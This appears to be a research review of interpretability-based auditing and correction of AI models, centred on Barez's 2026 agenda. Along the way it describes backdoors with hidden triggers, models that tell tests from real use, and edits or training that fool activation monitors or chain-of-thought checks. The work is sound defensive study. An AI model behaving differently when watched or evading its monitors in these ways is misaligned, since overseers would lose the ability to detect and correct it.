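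For example, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models contain a dangerous mechanism (the numbers are invented). A test detects it in 90 of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of the 900 safe models. That means 865 models pass, 855 safe and 10 dangerous, so a clean result lowers the risk that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.2%.

Suppose the mechanism can take two equally common forms and the test can detect only one. The test still finds 45 of the 50 models with that form, but it misses the remaining 5 and all 50 models with the other form. Of the 910 models that pass, 55 are dangerous, or about 6%.

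| Test (5% false alarms in each case) | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| Detects 90% of one form and none of the other | 55 | 910 | 6.0% |
| Detects 100% of one form and none of the other | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |

Perfecting or repeating the test for the visible form would hardly help. The auditor needs a different test that can detect the other form. The remaining risk also depends on how common the mechanism is to begin with. If half of all models had it, almost 10% of the models that passed even the test that detects 90% of cases would still have it.

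In practice nobody knows these figures. Researchers can estimate a detection rate by planting mechanisms in models and asking others to find them, but mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be harder to spot. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 competition, organised by Stephen Casper and colleagues, in which people used interpretability tools to look for backdoors planted in image-recognition networks. The detection rate was 49%, much higher than with methods that rely on existing data. With the false alarms and starting risk from the example, a 49% detection rate would leave a risk of about 5.6%.

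A clean result can also become outdated if the model is trained further. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained three small language models to find names in text, including place names. They ranked the neurons in each model by how strongly each neuron responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero and trained the model again.

The F1 score measures performance from 0 to 1, combining the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. In DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model, the score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the removal, then recovered to 0.915 after only two passes through the training data. The neurons that responded to place names had been most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. An auditor who checked only the original location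 could have concluded that the concept was still gone.

The recovery is not very surprising, because Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the task that required the concept. It does not show that a dangerous ability would return after an ordinary update. The evidence is also weaker for DistilGPT2, another of the three models. Removing its supposed place-name neurons lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219, so the ranking may not have found the neurons that mattered most. Still, the experiment gives auditors a good reason to repeat their checks after further training and to search the whole network.

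### Whether interpretability should decide what people may use

Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators should not make understanding a model's internals the deciding condition for its use. They compare AI with surgery, where society relies on training, exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence rather than on a theory of how surgeons think.

They would authorise a particular use of a model rather than the model in general, because a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. Each use would need a defined domain, outputs that someone can check independently, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Strength in one area could not make up for the lack of another, so a hospital with excellent interpretability evidence would still need a plan for monitoring.

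This rule would be demanding. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that the documents for only 62 (9%) included a prospective study for monitoring after release. A regulator who applied the rule strictly to those documents would have to reject most of the devices.

Konrad and colleagues also cite a 2026 clinical study by Sanjay Basu and colleagues, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it. Konrad's group concludes that understanding a model does not necessarily mean being able to control it. That is a fair point against relying on interpretability to fix models, but the result is partly encouraging for auditors because the internal evidence contained warnings that were missing from the output.

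The comparison with surgeons is weakest for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing 2025 work by Needham and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real use, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, while people scored 0.92. Monitoring after release might reveal a hidden behaviour, but perhaps only after it had done harm.

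Konrad and colleagues accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that it is necessary where no other signal is reliable. Orgad and colleagues go further, saying that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability. Neither group claims that interpretability alone is enough, so they disagree mainly about how often it is necessary. The case for institutional safeguards is strong for the surgery model, because doctors can check its advice and hospitals can track patient outcomes, but much weaker for a model that might behave dangerously only when a rare trigger appears.

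Making interpretability the deciding condition would also give companies a reason to exaggerate what they understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example from 2023, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation by falsely claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem.

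## The 2026 proposal for automated model auditing and correction

Barez's January 2026 agenda builds on the idea that one way to test an explanation of a model is to act on it. Someone who has correctly explained why a model gives bad advice should be able to use the explanation to improve the advice. Barez proposes a system in which a doctor or another expert questions a model in ordinary language, spots a mistake and has the system correct the model permanently. He wrote in his announcement that he had been developing the agenda with collaborators since May.

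### How the system would work

The expert uses the target model, for instance one that advises on surgery. A second language model, the investigator, takes the target's activations as input and answers questions about them. An agent, also built on a language model, turns the expert's requests into steps and chooses a tool, such as the investigator, for each step.

The investigator's training follows LatentQA, a method that Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt published in 2024. Researchers give the target an input with a known property, such as an instruction to respond as Harry Potter. They record the activations and pair them with a question about the persona and its correct answer, "Harry Potter". They train the investigator to produce that answer from the activations, and repeat this with many other properties.

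Barez argues that people can trust such an investigator to a known extent, because researchers know which properties they trained it to detect. This is an advantage over a chain of thought, which researchers can't check against known answers. But those known answers only cover what was in the input, not how the target used it. An investigator could learn to detect that a record mentions age and then report age as an influence even if the target ignored it, a weakness probes share. To avoid this, researchers would need training examples in which they had already tested whether the property changed the answer.

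In the agenda's main example, a doctor asks the target whether a patient should have surgery and which biological factors it considered. The investigator answers that the decision depended mainly on cardiovascular condition and age, but that hair colour and body mass index also influenced it. The doctor replies that hair colour should not matter and asks the system to remove its influence.

The agent turns this request into a question, "Is hair color influencing the decision?", and a desired answer, "No". It also chooses which part of the network to change. The probability that the investigator answers "No" depends on the target's activations, which depend on the target's weights. A training procedure can therefore calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that probability, and repeatedly adjust the weights until "No" becomes the likely answer. The system then runs test cases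 through the edited target and asks the investigator the same question again.

The change stays in the weights, so it affects every later patient. Barez sees this as an advantage over an instruction in a prompt, which lasts for one conversation. The system would also keep the questions and desired answers so developers could reuse them to train other models.

The agenda's eight research questions follow the same order. Three are about understanding a decision by proposing hypotheses, locating the components responsible and testing what those components do. One is about explaining the result in the expert's terms. Two cover choosing and verifying a correction, and the final two cover hallucinations and whether corrections last.

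### The outcome of an edit as ground truth

Barez complains that interpretability has "no systematic ground truth", meaning no agreed way to check whether an explanation is correct. He proposes using the outcomes of interventions as the test. By this test, an explanation "captured something real" if it helps an expert find an error they could not see before, and a localisation was correct if an edit based on it fixes the problem.

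He contrasts this with Predictive Concept Decoders, which Vincent Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025. One part of that system compresses a model's activations into 16 concepts, and another predicts the model's behaviour from those concepts alone. Its developers trained it on about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and score it on how accurately it predicts. Such a system could correctly predict that the surgery model will advise against an operation, but still not help a doctor see that the advice is wrong. Barez would accept a less general system if experts could act on its explanations.

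Barez's investigator also learns by predicting correct answers, and he says a Predictive Concept Decoder could supply parts of his system. His approach differs mainly in how he would judge success.

To measure it, he proposes planting defects in models and checking whether the system helps people find and remove them.

| Planted defect | How researchers would create it | What the system should do |
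|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Train the model to respond to a hidden trigger | Notice it without a hint, locate it and remove it |
| Bias | Fine-tune the model to treat some groups differently | Reveal the assumption so that an expert can have it corrected |
| False fact | Edit or fine-tune the model's knowledge | Reveal the error and correct related answers too |
| Unfaithful reasoning | Train the model to write plausible steps while using a shortcut | Detect the mismatch and find the real mechanism |

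The main measure is the error detection rate, the share of planted errors that experts find when they have the system's explanation. Barez would compare it with the rate for experts who have only the model's answer or its chain of thought. He would also count false alarms, because an explanation that led experts to flag everything would achieve a perfect detection rate. He would judge the edits by their fix rate, which is the share of new cases in which the problem is gone, and by their side effects, which are changes in unrelated abilities.

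The agenda lists its three safety applications as future research and reports no experiments, although its abstract reads "We evaluate the framework on three safety applications". Barez used the same sentence to advertise a talk on 5 February, *How can we automate Interpretability to help people make better and faster decisions?* (2026).

Planted defects also provide less ground truth than Barez suggests. He writes that researchers who plant a backdoor can verify whether the system found the right components. But researchers who train a backdoor into a model know only its trigger and the resulting behaviour, not which components produce that behaviour. They know the location only if they plant the defect by editing specific weights, as he proposes for some of the false facts, or if they use a mechanism that others have already mapped.

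### Why a fix can work when the explanation is wrong

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already cast doubt on whether a successful edit shows that the localisation was correct. They studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To estimate where the model stored each fact, they scrambled its representation of the fact's subject so that it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Separately, they edited single layers to make the model give a false answer instead.

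In every layer the researchers tried except the last, edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average, even though they should have worked best in the layers where the fact seemed to be. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the estimated location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a different behaviour. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, has 1,024 attention heads, which move information between words. Wang and Veitch used probes to choose the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect. That looked like good evidence that the probes had found where the model represents truth.

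The evidence disappeared when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, because random heads then often worked as well as the chosen ones. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 heads one at a time, and five matched the effect of fine-tuning the whole model, although none of the five had scored well on the probe.

This result is especially relevant to the hair-colour example because that edit was also made by training. With enough freedom, training can install a behaviour in a place previously unrelated to it. Disabling a component leaves less room for this, so a fix that works by ablation is probably better evidence. Researchers could also make the same trained edit at random locations to see whether it works equally well, but the agenda's measures do not include this comparison.

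Barez also proposes testing whether researchers can predict what an edit will do before they make it. For instance, removing a component that tracks only age should not change the advice for young, high-risk patients. This is a better test of an explanation than whether the fix works, because a mistaken explanation might still lead to a successful fix but would probably lead to wrong predictions. A working fix is useful evidence for an explanation, but "ground truth" is too strong a term for it. Four months later, Lee and colleagues, including Barez, set out a similar requirement that explanations be predictive.

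### Whether the investigator can check its own edit

The last step of the hair-colour example has a separate problem. The system trains the target until the investigator answers "No", so a second "No" shows little more than that the training succeeded. The target may have stopped using hair colour, or it may still use it but produce activations from which the investigator no longer detects this. Chains of thought have the same weakness when developers train models to write reasoning that passes a monitor.

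*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a model, DarkIdol, whose safety behaviour was modified while the overall pattern of activations in its middle layers stayed intact. Checking those activations alone therefore cannot detect this kind of change.

The investigator may also misinterpret an edited target because it was trained on the original. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), researchers usually test activation monitors on the same model they developed them for. Barez cites more encouraging work showing that Activation Oracles, a method closely related to LatentQA, also worked on fine-tuned versions of a model. A version trained specifically to change the investigator's answer is a harder case.

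The agenda's verification stage addresses this objection by including tests that do not use the investigator. The system would try the edited model on a varied set of patients and run broad benchmarks to look for damage. It would also check for substitutes, such as date of birth in a model that has stopped using age. For hair colour, a tester could change only that detail in many records and see whether the recommendation ever changes.

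Work on image generators shows why such a check is valuable. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) describes training an image model until a decoder of its activations gave the desired answers, for example that the medium was pencil and not photography. The researchers judged success by the images, which changed as intended, so training a model through a decoder can change the model's behavior as well as the decoder's answers. But image style is much easier to check by eye than the reasons for a medical recommendation.

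The reply is a convincing defence of the edit if the behavioural tests decide whether the edit worked. The agenda is inconsistent about this, because its worked example treats the investigator's second answer as "confirming the correction worked". The behavioural tests also do not show whether the investigator's original explanation was right, and they cover only the inputs that someone tries. An auditor could get further evidence from a second investigator that played no part in the edit.

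### What the existing parts can do

Barez and his co-authors have built some of the tools the agent would use. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) trace how a model answers one question. They look for a small set of connections that can reproduce the answer when the other connections carry values from an altered question that lacks the key information.

Their score compares how strongly the full model favours the correct answer on the original question (*m*) and on the altered question (*a*) with how strongly the small circuit favours it on the original question (*c*). The score is 1 − |*m* − *c*| / |*m* − *a*|, with a minimum of zero. With invented values of *m* = 0.80, *a* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.56, the circuit would score 1 − 0.24/0.60 = 0.6.

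Wu and Barez report the same score, on average, for multiple-choice exam questions in a model with 1 billion parameters. Their circuits used only 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total, whereas an existing method needed about 200,000 to do as well. However, they built circuits from each question and nine paraphrases of it, then kept the one with the highest score, which inflates the result. When they looked more closely at one simpler question, the circuits they compared shared only 66 of their 500 connections. A doctor who asked why the model gave its answer could therefore get a rather different circuit depending on the wording.

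Wu and Barez also tried a correction on 32 sentences where GPT-2 Small strongly preferred the stereotypical pronoun. The average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.542. Switching off the gender-related features in the best circuits reduced the gap by 0.063, about 12%, compared with 0.011 for the worst circuits. More faithful circuits led to better edits, as predicted in the agenda, but most of the bias remained.

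In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. Their method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder to split parts of a model's weights into features. The researchers pick features that promote words related to a concept, check them by hand, suppress them and rebuild the weights. They erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter and guns, from two models. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's score.

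| Test after erasure | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the erased concept | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Questions about similar topics | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| General knowledge | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Erased concept, after retraining on related text | 51.5% | 65.4% |

The last row is the most important for safety. The retraining text did not contain the answers to the test questions, so much of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. Rival methods generally did worse, and with all four of them, Llama recovered at least 93% of its original score.

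Barez rates the robustness of his proposed edits as "High" and argues that no prompt can restore a behaviour once the necessary components are gone. Adversarial prompts had a negligible effect in preliminary tests of PISCES, but the retraining results show how hard it is to remove all the necessary components. Barez acknowledges in his list of limitations that he cannot guarantee the complete removal of any capability because networks are redundant.

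The doctor wants the surgery model to stop using hair colour to decide who gets an operation, but still know what hair colour is. PISCES instead removes a model's knowledge of a concept. Barez suggests using it to erase the association between age and risk, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test that use. PISCES also worked less well when the autoencoder had no clear feature for a concept, such as uranium, which a safety regulator may care about.

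There is no sign yet of a complete system. Barez's project description for the Foresight Institute's *An Automated Interpretability-Driven System for Model Auditing and Control* (2026) begins "We will build". In May 2026 the TSG Lab publication list included the agenda and several of the component papers, but no paper on a finished system. Barez warns that running every stage may take too much computation for real-time use with the largest models.

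### Auditing a model that keeps changing

The agenda makes three brief points about governance. Auditors could use the tools to verify claims about a model's mechanisms. Finding the component that caused a harmful output could help establish responsibility. The proposed measures could inform standards for interpretability tools.

The point about standards is the most useful now, because a regulator could ask the seller of any such tool how often it detects errors and how often it raises false alarms. The point about responsibility is weaker, since knowing which component produced bad advice does not settle whether to blame the developer, the hospital or a doctor who requested an earlier edit.

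Combining auditing with correction also creates a conflict of interest, because auditors who repair the faults they find will be checking their own work. It would be safer for the auditor to report the fault, the developer to fix it, and the auditor to retest the model with methods the developer did not use for the fix.

A larger problem is that after a permanent edit, the model in use is no longer the one the auditor examined. Barez had described this problem a day before the agenda came out, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). He imagines a coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Some object when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less often, and the original safety evaluation no longer describes how it behaves.

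He suggests continuous certification, detailed logs of what a model has learned, and limits on how far it may drift before someone must evaluate it again. He also considers how to remove a harmful pattern by surgically modifying a model's weights, and writes that "we don't know how to do this reliably". The agenda is a plan for learning how, so the two texts are consistent, but a regulator should not yet rely on such edits.

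The agenda's edits would be easier to oversee than the coding assistant's learning, because each edit starts with a recorded request and leads to a set of tests. The number of edits would still make oversight difficult. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov, Barez and colleagues, argues that testing a system after every change would be ideal but is infeasible when changes are frequent and differ between users. It recommends that evaluators explore in advance how a system could change and forecast where it is heading. Changes can also have odd side effects. In one case the paper cites, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often.

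Barez acknowledges that two corrections could combine to cause a new problem. With twenty corrections, there are 190 pairs to test, not counting larger combinations.

The corrections may also be wrong. Experts are scarce and sometimes disagree, and Barez warns that a model could absorb their biases and blind spots. In his proposal, the doctor who requests an edit also approves it, though it will affect other doctors' patients. Those doctors may trust the model too much if they believe the system catches every error. A hospital could reduce these risks by collecting requests, having other clinicians review them, and releasing the accepted edits together as a new version. Corrections would take longer to reach patients, but auditors could test a model that stays the same between releases.
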